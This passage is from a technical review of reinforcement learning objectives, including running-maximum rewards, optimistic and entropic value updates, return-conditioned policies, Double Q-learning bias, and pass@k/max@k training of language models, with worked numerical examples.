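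An agent that tracks the running maximum still needs reward information after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026), a paper on agents with several goals, discusses policies that depend on past rewards and suggests that a learned reward model can supply this information once the agent is in use. A max-reward robot trained in a simulator would likewise need to measure or estimate its rewards in the real world, where the simulator no longer provides them.

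The same device appears in work on risk. Conditional value at risk is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, and it also depends on the reward an agent has accumulated so far. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) therefore added accumulated reward to the state. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes their update, which also divides by γ at each step. According to the paper, the resulting rewards are sparse, which makes it hard for a learning algorithm to tell which actions produced them.

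### Experiments in mazes and with a robot arm

Veviurko and colleagues tested their update in PPO and TD3, two widely used learning algorithms. The agent controls a ball in a maze by accelerating it in two dimensions, and succeeds if the ball reaches the goal within 1,000 steps. One maze has a fixed goal, and the other has a goal placed at random in one of two locations for each attempt.

They tried several reward functions. Rewarding only the goal gave inconsistent results because the agent often failed to find it. Rewarding straight-line closeness to the goal created misleading peaks next to walls. A reward based on distance through the maze worked better overall. For this reward, they divided the maze into cells and rewarded the agent in every cell, or only in every second, third or fourth cell along the path, with larger rewards closer to the goal.

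The max-reward algorithms worked at all four spacings. The standard algorithms tended to settle on poor policies as the paying cells became sparser. The likely reason is the same as in the five-state row: moves to a better-paying cell become rarer, and max-reward learning needs fewer of them. The max-reward agent's readiness to leave a small reward it has already collected may also have helped. (The paper's conclusion says that max-reward agents are "more prone" to getting stuck, but the argument in the body is the reverse.)

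The algorithms differed in discounting as well as in objective. The standard algorithms used γ = 0.99, while the max-reward versions used 0.995 for TD3 and 0.999 for PPO. A reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value at 0.999 but 5% at 0.99, so weaker discounting may explain some of the advantage. However, Veviurko and colleagues favored the standard algorithms in designing the rewards. They tuned the distance-based reward on those algorithms, and subtracted 1 from every reward for those algorithms because this improved their results.

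A further test checks the theory more directly by comparing the naive rule with the running-maximum rule. The researchers made the maze random by sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one, and rewarded the agent in every third cell. TD3 with the running maximum solved this maze, while TD3 with the naive rule gave highly inconsistent results.

Max-reward TD3 learned the two robot arm tasks from the previous section, and standard TD3 did not. In both tasks, an arm with seven joints has 100 steps to move a puck to a target. In one task the arm can push the puck all the way. In the other the target is out of reach, so the arm must slide the puck with the right force. The reward at each step is minus the distance between puck and target. Researchers had already found that standard algorithms fail on these tasks without special techniques, so the result shows that max-reward TD3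 can learn them, but not how it compares with the best alternatives.

### Rewarding only improvements

The running maximum also makes it possible to turn the problem back into an ordinary sum. The previous section described systems that pay an agent only for beating its record. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this works under chance. If h is the running maximum before a step, the agent receives

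max(0, r − h)

for that step instead of r, and h becomes part of the state. The first reward counts in full.

In the example with the two bets, the agent first receives 6. The wide bet then adds an improvement of 6 or 0, which averages 3, and the narrow bet adds 3 or 1, which averages 2. The totals are 9 and 8, which are the expected highest rewards. The improvements along any path add up to its highest reward, so their expected sum equals the expected highest reward for every policy. A designer can therefore put a small layer of code between the environment and an existing expected-sum algorithm, without changing either, and keep the algorithm's guarantees.

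The same method works for many other objectives. At each step, the agent receives the change in its score since the last step, and the state must hold whatever is needed to calculate that change. For the lowest reward, this is the running minimum. For an average, it is the total so far and the number of steps. In the worst case, the state must hold every past reward, which makes learning slow, but a few numbers were enough for the objectives that Nägele and colleagues considered.

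They too give a small example in which earlier methods fail because they ignore past rewards. The agent wants to maximise the expected minimum of two rewards, and its best second action depends on whether the first reward was 1 or −1. In a larger experiment, agents had to land a simulated spacecraft without letting it go too fast at any moment. One group received a penalty for its highest speed during the flight, calculated with the running maximum, and the other for the square of its speed at every step. With five agents per setting, the first group consistently achieved a better balance between landing well and limiting its top speed. The first group's objective combines a sum with a maximum, and the maximum is a cost.

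*Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with discounting, the improvements no longer add up exactly to the final result. For rewards of 3 and then 9 at γ = 0.9, the improvements are 3 and 6, and their discounted sum is 3 + 5.4 = 8.4, while the highest discounted reward is only 8.1. Rewards of 0 and then 9 give a sum of just 8.1, so an agent trained this way gains from reaching its peak in stages. The paper's simplest remedy is to reward the agent once, at the end.

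Another remedy is to measure improvements against the rescaled running maximum of Veviurko and colleagues. After a reward of 3, the running maximum becomes 3/0.9 = 3.33 at the next step, so a reward of 9 counts as an improvement of 5.67. Discounted by one step, this is 5.1, and the total is 3 + 5.1 = 8.1, the discounted value of the 9. The cancellation works for any path because the discounted improvement at each step equals the increase in the highest discounted reward so far. Someone who finds improvement-based rewards in code should therefore check whether γ is below 1 and, if it is, whether the stored maximum is multiplied by 1/γ at each step.

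### Tracking whole distributions

The naive rule fails because it reduces each state's future to one average. Tang and colleagues describe an algorithm that updates the whole probability distribution and averages only at the end. For a fixed policy, a state's distribution results from drawing a reward r and a next state, drawing a later highest reward from the next state's distribution, and taking the larger of r and γ times that later reward.

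If the policy takes the wide bet, the highest reward from that point on is 12 or 0 with equal probability. Taking the maximum of each outcome and the first reward of 6 gives 12 or 6, with the correct average of 9. The state does not need to include a running maximum for this calculation.

Choosing the best policy is harder. If the agent compares the two bets by their averages, it finds 6 against 8 and again takes the narrow bet. To choose correctly, it would have to compare the averages of max(6, G), which requires knowing that it already has a 6. In longer problems, later decisions also depend on the running maximum, so no single distribution describes the best continuation from a state. Tang and colleagues leave a full investigation of the random case to future work.

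Veviurko and colleagues note that the running-maximum values contain the same information as a distribution. For a fixed policy, raising y slightly raises the expected value of max(y, G) only when G is below y. The slope of the value with respect to y is therefore the probability that G does not exceed y. For the wide bet, the value rises from 6 to 12 as y rises from 0 to 12. This slope of one half matches the even chance of receiving 0. Veviurko and colleagues suggest that learning this extra information may help training, as it does for standard agents.

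### Keeping the worst cost low on the way to a goal

A maximum can also measure harm. A robot that crosses a building may care less about its total effort than about the single most dangerous passage. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, combine such a maximum with ordinary sums. The agent must reach a goal, and minimises the expected highest cost of any single step along the way. Jensen's inequality rules out the simple update here too, so they add the running maximum of the costs, λ, to the state:

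J(s, λ) = minₐ E[ J(s′, max(λ, c)) ]

Here c is the cost of the step, and J equals λ at the goal. There is no discounting, so no division by γ.

This update removes any incentive to reach the goal. Suppose a robot has already incurred a cost of 1, waiting has a cost of 1 per step, and entering the goal has a cost of 5. Waiting never raises the robot's highest cost, so it can avoid the cost of 5 by waiting for ever. The update has more than one solution in this example, although Zhang and colleagues argue that its solution is unique because the update is monotone and bounded. The equation for the waiting robot reduces to J = min(J, 5), which every number up to 5 satisfies. An iteration that starts at 0 stays there, and the planner never sends the robot to the goal.

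Their remedy is to add a deadline. The state also records how many steps remain, and a robot that has not arrived by the end receives a very large penalty. One can then calculate the values backwards from the deadline, which leaves only one solution. This makes the state larger, with a separate set of values for each number of remaining steps.

Zhang and colleagues then add objectives in strict order of priority. The planner first finds the actions that keep the expected highest cost at its minimum, or within a small tolerance of it. Among these, it picks the ones with the lowest total cost, then applies any remaining objectives in the same way. The planner has to keep track of λ even when minimising a total, since λ determines which actions are still allowed.

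They demonstrated this on a small grid whose two halves connect through two gateways. The gateways have costs of 30 and 90, every other square has a cost of 20, and the robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring square. With a deadline of 200 steps and a penalty of 1,000,000 for missing it, the robot crossed at the gateway with a cost of 30 in the run they show, and did so again when it also had to visit several places in order and avoid an obstacle. These runs illustrate the method but do not compare it with alternatives. The separation of the two objectives is the useful part for someone designing a safe system, because a low total cost can no longer compensate for one very dangerous step.

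### The extremal update

Chan and colleagues use a different update to simulate a peak-seeking person:

V(s) = maxₐ E[ max(r, (1 − α)r + αV(s′)) ]

They describe this extremal person as maximising the expected maximum reward along a path. At α = 0 the person cares only about the immediate reward, and as α approaches 1 they are supposed to maximise the expected highest reward of the whole path. The update is easier to analyse after subtracting r from both terms inside the maximum:

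V(s) = maxₐ E[ r + α × max(0, V(s′) − r) ]

The person gets the present reward plus a share α of the amount by which the future is better than the present. A worse future has no effect.

For α between 0 and 1, however, the value is not the highest reward, even without chance. The following two-step paths end after the second reward:

| Rewards | Highest reward | Value at α = 0 | Value at α = 0.9 | Value at α = 1 |
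|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, then 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9, then 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0, then 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 5, then 9.5 | 9.5 | 5 | 9.05 | 9.5 |
| −8, then 10 | 10 | −8 | 8.2 | 10 |

At α = 0.9, the person prefers rewards of 5 then 9.5 to rewards of 0 then 10, although the peak is lower and comes at the same time. A max-reward agent with γ = 0.9 would prefer 0 then 10, which it values at 9 against 8.55. The extremal person also gives a little weight to the penalty of 8, which a pure peak-seeker ignores. So α does more than discount later peaks, and it cannot simply replace γ in the naive rule.

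When α is below 1, the extremal update is exactly equivalent to ordinary planning by someone who believes they can choose to keep receiving the current reward r for ever, and who makes that choice after seeing where the step has led. This planner adds up rewards with discount factor α and multiplies the total by 1 − α, so keeping the current reward is worth exactly r, and going on is worth (1 − α)r + αV(s′). On a path whose rewards keep rising, the planner never chooses to keep a reward before the peak, and values the path like an ordinary discounter who expects the peak to last.

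When α is below 1, each round of the update multiplies the distance between any two sets of value estimates by at most α, so there is a single solution. At α = 1, the update becomes V(s) = maxₐ E[max(r, V(s′))], the naive rule without discounting, and a single solution is no longer guaranteed. In a process without end, any constant above the highest possible reward solves this equation. If the top reward is 3 and every state has a value of 100, the update returns max(3, 100) = 100 in every state. All actions then have the same value, whatever their rewards.

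The iteration must therefore start at or below the smallest possible reward, so that the values rise only as far as the rewards justify. Starting at zero is safe if no reward is negative, but if all of them are negative, zero is one of the false solutions. Some learning algorithms start with high values to encourage exploration, which would be a mistake here. Setting α just below 1 avoids the false solutions in principle, but corrects a bad start slowly. With a constant reward of 3, a starting value of 100 and α = 0.99, the error takes more than 500 rounds to fall below 0.5.

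The remaining difference between the extremal update and the max-reward objective comes from chance. At α = 1, an extremal person who faces the two bets after a reward of 6 values the wide bet at 6 and the narrow bet at 8, so they take the narrow one. A person who maximised their expected highest reward would take the wide bet and expect 9. Under the freezing interpretation, they differ because the extremal person can keep the 6 only by stopping, while the maximiser keeps it as a record and continues. The extremal person's choices also depend only on the current state, so this person would take the narrow bet even after a first reward of 0.

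Chan and colleagues' description is therefore exact only when α = 1 and actions have certain outcomes. Many of their simulations involve chance, since every action in the randomly generated problems can lead to two different states. Their results on reward inference concern people who follow the extremal update and may not carry over to people who keep track of their best moment so far.

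## Writing optimism about chance into a value update

Chan and colleagues simulate an optimist by changing only the transition probabilities in the standard Bellman update:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P^ω(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where P^ω(s′ | s, a) is proportional to P(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω × [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]).

The planner multiplies the true probability of each outcome by exp(ω × the outcome's value), then rescales the results to add up to 1. At ω = 0 every factor is 1, which gives the standard planner. A very large positive ω, which represents extreme optimism, puts almost all the probability on the best possible outcome, and a very large negative ω puts almost all of it on the worst. An outcome with a true probability of zero stays at zero for any ω.

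### A sure 5 or a one-in-ten chance of 10

Suppose a person can take a sure 5 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The optimist believes that the chance of winning is

0.1 × exp(10ω) / (0.1 × exp(10ω) + 0.9)

and switches to the gamble when this passes one half. That happens when exp(10ω) = 9, so at ω = (ln 9)/10 ≈ 0.22.

An agent with the entropic objective keeps the true odds. It values the gamble at (1/ω) log(0.9 + 0.1 × exp(10ω)), where the exponential gives high rewards extra weight. Setting this value equal to 5 and writing x for exp(5ω) gives x² − 10x + 9 = 0, so x is 1 or 9. The solution x = 1 corresponds to ω = 0, where the formula does not apply. The solution x = 9 gives the switching point, ω = (ln 9)/5 ≈ 0.44.

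| ω | Optimist's believed chance of winning | Gamble's value to the optimist | Gamble's entropic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
| 0.22 | 0.50 | 5.01 | 2.68 |
| 0.44 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 5.01 |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 10.00 | 7.70 |

For small ω, the optimist adds about ω times the variance to the average, and the entropic agent adds about half as much. The thresholds differ by a factor of exactly two here because the sure payoff of 5 is half the prize. If the sure payoff were 3, the thresholds would be 0.13 for the optimist and 0.25 for the entropic agent.

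A formula known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses, connects the two agents. Imagine a planner that may believe any odds it likes but pays for departing from the true ones. The price is 1/ω times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best beliefs for this planner are exactly the optimist's, and its value after paying is the entropic value. At the optimist's threshold, moving the chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.5 costs 2.32 points, and 5 − 2.32 = 2.68. The optimist gets the same beliefs free of charge. (*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) gives the same relation for costs, where a risk-seeking agent looks for the lowest total of average cost and price.)

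An optimist with ω = 0.3 and an entropic agent with ω = 0.6 both gamble, so an observer cannot tell from a single choice which agent made it. Asking for a forecast would distinguish them, because the optimist would put the chance of winning at 69% and the entropic agent would put it at 10%.

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) simulate a decision-maker who is penalized for biased beliefs. This person is optimistic about which theory of how the world works is true, and only indirectly about outcomes. If they think the gamble's true chance is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, they cannot believe in a chance above 0.15, however large ω is. The gamble is therefore worth at most 1.5 to them, and they keep the sure 5. In this model, someone who is certain of the odds cannot be optimistic about them, whereas Chan and colleagues' optimist distorts the odds even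 when they are known.

### Optimists who take fewer risks

Optimism can favour the safer action. When Sam is sick, the true chance of recovery is 0.5 after resting and 0.1 after a party, which makes resting better by 1.81 points. With ω = 0.1, Sam believes the chances are 0.71 and 0.21, so resting seems better by 2.47 points. The gap grows because mild optimism raises an even chance more than a small one. Sam goes to the party only once ω passes about 0.38, when Sam expects to recover either way.

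### The units of reward

Since ω multiplies a reward, its effect depends on the reward's units. If the prizes are in cents instead of euros, the sure 5 becomes 500 and the optimist's threshold falls from 0.22 to 0.0022. The entropic objective has the same weakness, and *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why ω is hard to set in practice. The length of the task matters too, because the update uses the value of an outcome including all the rewards that follow it. When more future reward is at stake, the same ω distorts the odds more.

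The effect of a strength such as ω = 3.16 therefore depends on the rewards. Chan and colleagues use this strength in a simulated frozen lake of 5 by 5 squares, where a person sometimes slips sideways. Falling into a hole loses 10 points and reaching a goal earns up to 4. At ω = 3.16, each extra point multiplies an outcome's relative odds by about 24, so a 10-point loss seems practically impossible to the optimist. In places where a rational person steps away from the hole, the optimist risks falling in to head for the larger goal. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use the same update with strengths as extreme as −40 and 40.

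One remedy is to set a KL budget, which limits how far the believed probabilities may stray from the true ones, and let this determine ω. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* does this for pessimism, to train agents that cope with errors in their model of the world. For any feasible budget, exactly one strength uses all of it. Moving a probability from 0.1 to 0.5 takes a budget of 0.51, whether rewards are measured in euros or cents.

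### Optimism over many steps

Small distortions compound when success depends on several steps. Suppose a project has ten stages, each of which succeeds with probability 0.8. Finishing earns a reward of 10, and any failure ends the project with no reward. The true chance of finishing is 0.107, so the project is worth 1.07. An optimist with ω = 0.1 overrates each stage slightly, believing the chance of success is 0.85 at the first and 0.92 at the last. These beliefs imply a 0.29 chance of finishing and a value of 2.86.

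If the same project were a single draw with a chance of 0.107, the optimist would value it at 2.46. Dividing a gamble into stages makes it more attractive to the optimist, although nothing real has changed. The entropic agent values the project at 1.69 either way. Its update without discounting, which *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) sets out for a fixed policy, becomes for the best policy

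V(s) = maxₐ (1/ω) log Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω × [ r(s, a) + V(s′) ])

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so rewards already collected multiply every option's score by the same factor and cannot affect the choice. The entropic objective therefore doesn't need the running maximum that the max-reward objective has to keep in the state. According to Marthe and colleagues, it is the only non-linear way of scoring total reward that can be calculated exactly by a step-by-step update of this kind. They also prove that the best policy changes at only finitely many values of ω, and give an algorithm to find them. A designer can then compare a short list of policies instead of guessing a value of ω.

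For discounted tasks, *Beyond Expectation* (2026) distinguishes the entropic value of the discounted total from the result of a step-by-step update. Suppose the sure 5 and the gamble both arrive one step later, with γ = 0.9 and ω = 0.45. The sure option is then worth 4.5. A planner that calculates the gamble's entropic value and then discounts it gets 0.9 × 5.09 = 4.59, so it gambles. A planner that first discounts the prize to 9 gets 4.21, so it takes the sure option. Anyone who reports "the entropic value" of a discounted task should say which of the two they calculated.

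### More than one solution

The optimist's update can also have more than one solution. For example, a game might have a 0.9 probability of ending with no payment, and otherwise pay 1 and go on to another round. With γ = 0.9, the game is worth 0.11. For an optimist with ω = 0.8, repeated updates that start from a value of 0 settle at 0.30, but updates that start from 10 settle at 9.62. The high value persists because an optimist who thinks the next round is worth nearly 10 also thinks they are almost certain to reach it.

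Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in the same kind of weighted average, applied to actions instead of outcomes. In their example with two states and two actions, a learning algorithm kept switching between two solutions. They recommend the entropic formula with equal weights on all actions, and prove that it never moves two sets of values further apart. The proof also holds for unequal probabilities, so an entropic update that discounts the next state's value has one solution. In the game above, it gives 0.18 from either starting point. Anyone simulating optimists should run the update from a low and a high starting value, and report the starting value if the results differ.

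### The illusion of control

People also overestimate their control over random events. Chan and colleagues model this by raising each true probability to a power n and rescaling:

Pⁿ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σₛ″ P(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

At n = 1, the person judges the odds correctly. As n grows, they become certain that the most likely outcome will happen, and as n approaches 0, they treat all possible outcomes as equally likely. For a fair coin toss, the probability of heads stays at one half for any n.

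The illusion of control distorts probabilities without regard to the value of the outcomes, so it can make a person more cautious. At n = 2, the one-in-ten chance of 10 shrinks to 0.012. A 0.4 chance of 10 is worth 4 on average, which is better than a sure 3, but someone with n = 3 believes the chance is 0.23 and takes the 3. An observer can use long shots to tell the biases apart, since an optimist overrates a small chance of a large prize and a person with n above 1 underrates it. The power n also has no units, so it stays the same when the currency changes.

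### Planning as inference

Planners can become optimistic without anyone intending it, for example when planning is turned into probabilistic inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews methods that do this. Each step gets a yes-or-no variable called "optimality", which is true with probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward. (Subtracting a constant from all rewards keeps this probability at or below 1.) The planner then conditions on every step being optimal and infers which actions the agent probably took. A path's probability becomes proportional to its true probability times the exponential of its total reward.

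Without chance this works well, since the best path becomes the most probable. With chance, the knowledge that everything went well is evidence of good luck as well as good choices, and the planner builds the luck into its plan. The calculation gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp(V(s′)) ]

which is the entropic update with ω = 1. In the example above, the gamble is worth 7.70 against 5, and the resulting policy gambles 94% of the time. Levine describes the symptom as risk-seeking behaviour, in which one very good outcome dominates the calculation even if likelier outcomes are terrible.

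The remedy is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values, so that assuming success changes only the action probabilities. The update then uses the ordinary average of V(s′). The gamble's value falls to 1 and the policy chooses it 2% of the time, which is the usual randomness of a Boltzmann policy. Levine shows that this amounts to structured variational inference, a standard approximation that allows only parts of a distribution chosen in advance to change. In reward inference, Ziebart's principle of maximum causal entropy (2010) leads to the same correction, because it lets each choice depend only on what the person had seen by then. Ghosal and colleagues' model of human demonstrations uses the corrected update. An observer using the uncorrected one would in effect assume that the person seeks risk.

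Many implementations divide rewards by a temperature, which makes ω equal to 1 divided by the temperature. Under the uncorrected method, lowering the temperature to make the agent choose its preferred action more consistently also makes it more optimistic about chance outcomes.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the diagnosis and correction in Levine's review, calling the optimism an artifact of exact inference. Other researchers choose the entropic objective because it is risk-seeking, for example to coordinate several agents who each see part of a situation, or to train language models. In code, a logarithm of averaged exponentials over *actions* is a normal way to allow for random choice. The same expression over *next states* makes the agent optimistic about chance, which may be a mistake or a deliberate choice to seek risk.

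### Luck mistaken for skill

A return-conditioned policy, such as Decision Transformer, learns from records of past behaviour to predict the next action, given the state and the total reward that eventually followed. To use it, one specifies a high total reward and takes the action it predicts.

Suppose the records contain 1,000 people who took a guaranteed 5 and 1,000 who gambled, of whom 100 won 10 and 900 got nothing. A model conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles, because everyone who got 10 had gambled, and it earns 1 on average. If it is conditioned on a return of 5 instead, it takes the guaranteed 5. Conditioning on 10 excludes the 900 losing gambles, so more records with the same proportions would not help.

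*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem using a choice between three actions. One always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. Among the records that ended with a reward of 1, a third came from a gamble whose average reward is −2.5. A model that copies these records gets an average reward of −0.17 when asked for a reward of 1.

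They prove that a return-conditioned policy reliably achieves a target only if knowing that the target was reached reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. Their remedy, ESPER, first sorts the recorded runs into clusters. It trains one network to predict the next state from the cluster label, and another to choose labels that don't help the first. The labels then carry information about how the agent behaved but not about its luck. ESPER then replaces each run's total reward with the average for its cluster and trains the policy on these averages. In the gambling example, all the gambles of one kind would share a cluster and have the same poor average.

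The table gives each method's best average result, scaled so that 1 is the highest achievable average. CQL learns values from records without conditioning on the total.

| Task | Return-conditioned policy | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| the puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With only three runs per method, the smaller differences are uncertain, but the gambling result closely matches the theory. Paster and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for these methods hide the problem because they involve little or no chance. The failure persists even with unlimited data, so newer and larger models trained the same way will also fail wherever luck affects the totals. A developer can detect the problem by asking the policy for a range of totals and comparing each with the average it achieves.

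### The highest of several noisy estimates

Even a planner that uses the standard update can overstate values if it has to estimate them. Q-learning's target uses the highest action-value estimate, which tends to be too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 1.54. With two actions, the highest averages 0.56. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver show in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) that this overestimate grows with the number of actions.

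The error then spreads to earlier states, whose targets contain the inflated value. If every step adds an overstatement of 0.1 to the next state's value and γ is 0.99, the total overstatement approaches 9.9. Unlike the optimist's bias, this error does not depend on random outcomes, so it can arise in a deterministic game, and it shrinks as the estimates improve.

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of value estimates and trains them on different experiences. One set selects the best next action and the other supplies its value, so if the first set selects an action because it overestimates it, that overestimate isn't used as the action's value. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) notes that the method can instead underestimate values. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0, and the first set picks the wrong one a fifth of the time,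 the second set's estimate averages 0.8 instead of 1.

Double DQN, the widely used version of Double Q-learning for neural networks, trains only one network and takes its second value estimate from an older copy of that network, which shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) compared Double DQN's predicted values with the rewards it later collected in 57 Atari games, and found overestimation in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. They then trained two sets of estimates that share most of one network, each learning from the other's values. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. The aggregate score, measured relative to human players, rose by 31%.

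Two entirely separate networks often underestimated values, but their aggregate score was 23% above Double DQN's. Giving each network its own store of experiences lowered the estimates further and substantially harmed performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, also lists remaining estimation error as a limitation of Double DQN. More accurate values do not guarantee better play, so a developer who finds that an agent's predictions exceed its results should check whether a correction improves the results.

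## Training an agent for the best of several attempts

In the three-option example, the gamble became the best choice once the agent had five attempts. Developers of language models often sample many answers to a problem and keep one that passes a test, and some now train models for this use. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

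pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For graded rewards, the corresponding objective is the expected reward of the best attempt:

max@k = E[ max(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ) ]

When every reward is 0 or 1, max@k equals pass@k.

### Easy problems, hard problems and graded rewards

On a single pass-or-fail problem, pass@k rises whenever p does, so the policy with the highest p is best for every k. The objectives differ when one model has to handle many problems, because an increase in p is worth more on some problems than on others. The slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), and training for pass@k multiplies each problem's ordinary training signal by this weight. For k = 8:

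| Chance of success p | pass@8 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.0000008 |

Suppose a training step can raise p either from 0.9 to 0.95 on an easy problem or from 0.1 to 0.14 on a hard one. The easy problem offers the larger gain for a single attempt. With eight attempts, the model already solves the easy problem almost every time, while the step on the hard problem raises pass@8 from 0.57 to 0.70.

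Training for pass@k can also lower single-attempt accuracy, even if the training works perfectly. Suppose a model knows two methods and can't tell which one a problem needs. Method A solves 60% of problems and method B solves the other 40%. With one attempt, the model should always use A. With two attempts, it does best by choosing A with probability 0.6 and B otherwise on each attempt. This solves 76% of problems, compared with 60% if it always uses A, but its single-attempt accuracy drops from 60% to 52%.

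With graded rewards, the policy with the highest average reward can differ from the one with the highest max@2, even on a single problem. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares a policy with an average reward of 6 and a max@2 of 6 with one that has an average of 5 and a max@2 of 7.5. The first policy could give answers that always score 6, and the second could give answers that score 10 or 0 with equal probability.

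### Estimating max@k from a batch

Suppose four attempts at a problem earn rewards of 0, 0, 5 and 10, which average 3.75. One can estimate max@2, the expected highest reward from two attempts, by averaging the highest reward in each of the six possible pairs. Those rewards are 0, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 10, so the estimate is 6.67.

For larger batches there is a shortcut. After sorting n rewards from lowest to highest, the reward in position i is the highest in C(i−1, k−1) of the C(n, k) possible groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is therefore

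max@k ≈ Σᵢ C(i−1, k−1) × rᵢ / C(n, k)

In the example, the four rewards get weights of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If c of the n attempts pass and the rest fail, the formula becomes 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove that these estimates are correct on average if n is at least k, and that no estimate of pass@k is correct on average for smaller n. Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives estimates that are too low on average. With two successes in four attempts, it gives a pass@2 of 0.75, while the formula above gives 0.83.

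### Dividing the credit

Training also needs to assign each attempt a credit, which determines how much the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. The simplest method gives every answer in a group of k the group's highest reward. It is correct on average but noisy, because a worthless answer gets full credit whenever it shares a group with a good one. Zhang and colleagues call this "hitchhiking".

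RSPO and PKPO, Walder and Karkhanis's method, both credit an answer only with the amount by which it beats the best of k − 1 others. Their formulas differ but give the same credits, up to a constant factor. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that these credits are never negative, so their average is above zero, which adds noise to the updates. Their method, MaxPO, credits an answer with the expected best of a group that includes it minus the expected best of a group that excludes it. These credits add up to zero in every batch.

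For the four attempts above and k = 2, the credits are as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| Reward | Ordinary training | Group's highest reward | PKPO and RSPO | MaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | −3.33 |
| 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | −3.33 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 8.33 | 10 | 8.33 | 6.67 |

Ordinary training reinforces the answer worth 5 because it is above average. MaxPO neither reinforces nor discourages it, because the expected best of two attempts is 6.67 with or without it.

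The usual way to centre credits is to subtract the average credit of the other answers. Here that would bias the training, because each answer also affects the others' credits by competing with them. In a simulation by Takashiro and colleagues, the resulting error stayed about the same however many batches they averaged. MaxPO avoids the bias by leaving out two answers at a time when it computes the correction, which requires n to be at least k + 1.

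Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that their credits are never negative, because pushing down the probability of bad answers can make training unstable. Centring has done better in measurements so far. In training runs with a small Llama model, a proxy for update noise ended 77.4% lower with MaxPO than with PKPO.

Another approach starts from GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that divides each credit by the spread of rewards in the batch. Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted GRPO's credits to favour pass@k. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that, with many samples, this amounts to maximising (2/k) × arcsin(√pass@k). This quantity rises with pass@k, so the best achievable result on each problem is the same, but maximising it gives easy problems more relative weight. At k = 8, exact pass@k training weights a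 problem with p = 0.1 about 4.8 million times as heavily as one with p = 0.9, while the adjusted version weights it about 1,000 times as heavily. According to Takashiro and colleagues, the adjusted credits for any one problem are proportional to MaxPO's.

All of these methods can lose the training signal on easier problems. With 16 samples and k = 8, a problem with ten correct answers contributes nothing, because every group of eight contains a correct answer. Chen and colleagues therefore also propose mixing in some of the ordinary credit.

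### Measured gains and losses

Walder and Karkhanis trained two small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 16 attempts per problem. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems solved after ordinary training and after training for k = 8, averaged over three runs.

| Model and task | pass@1, ordinary | pass@1, k = 8 | pass@8, ordinary | pass@8, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, maths | 22.2 | 20.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
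| Llama, maths | 51.2 | 48.6 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| Gemma, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 55.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 71.1 | 76.8 |

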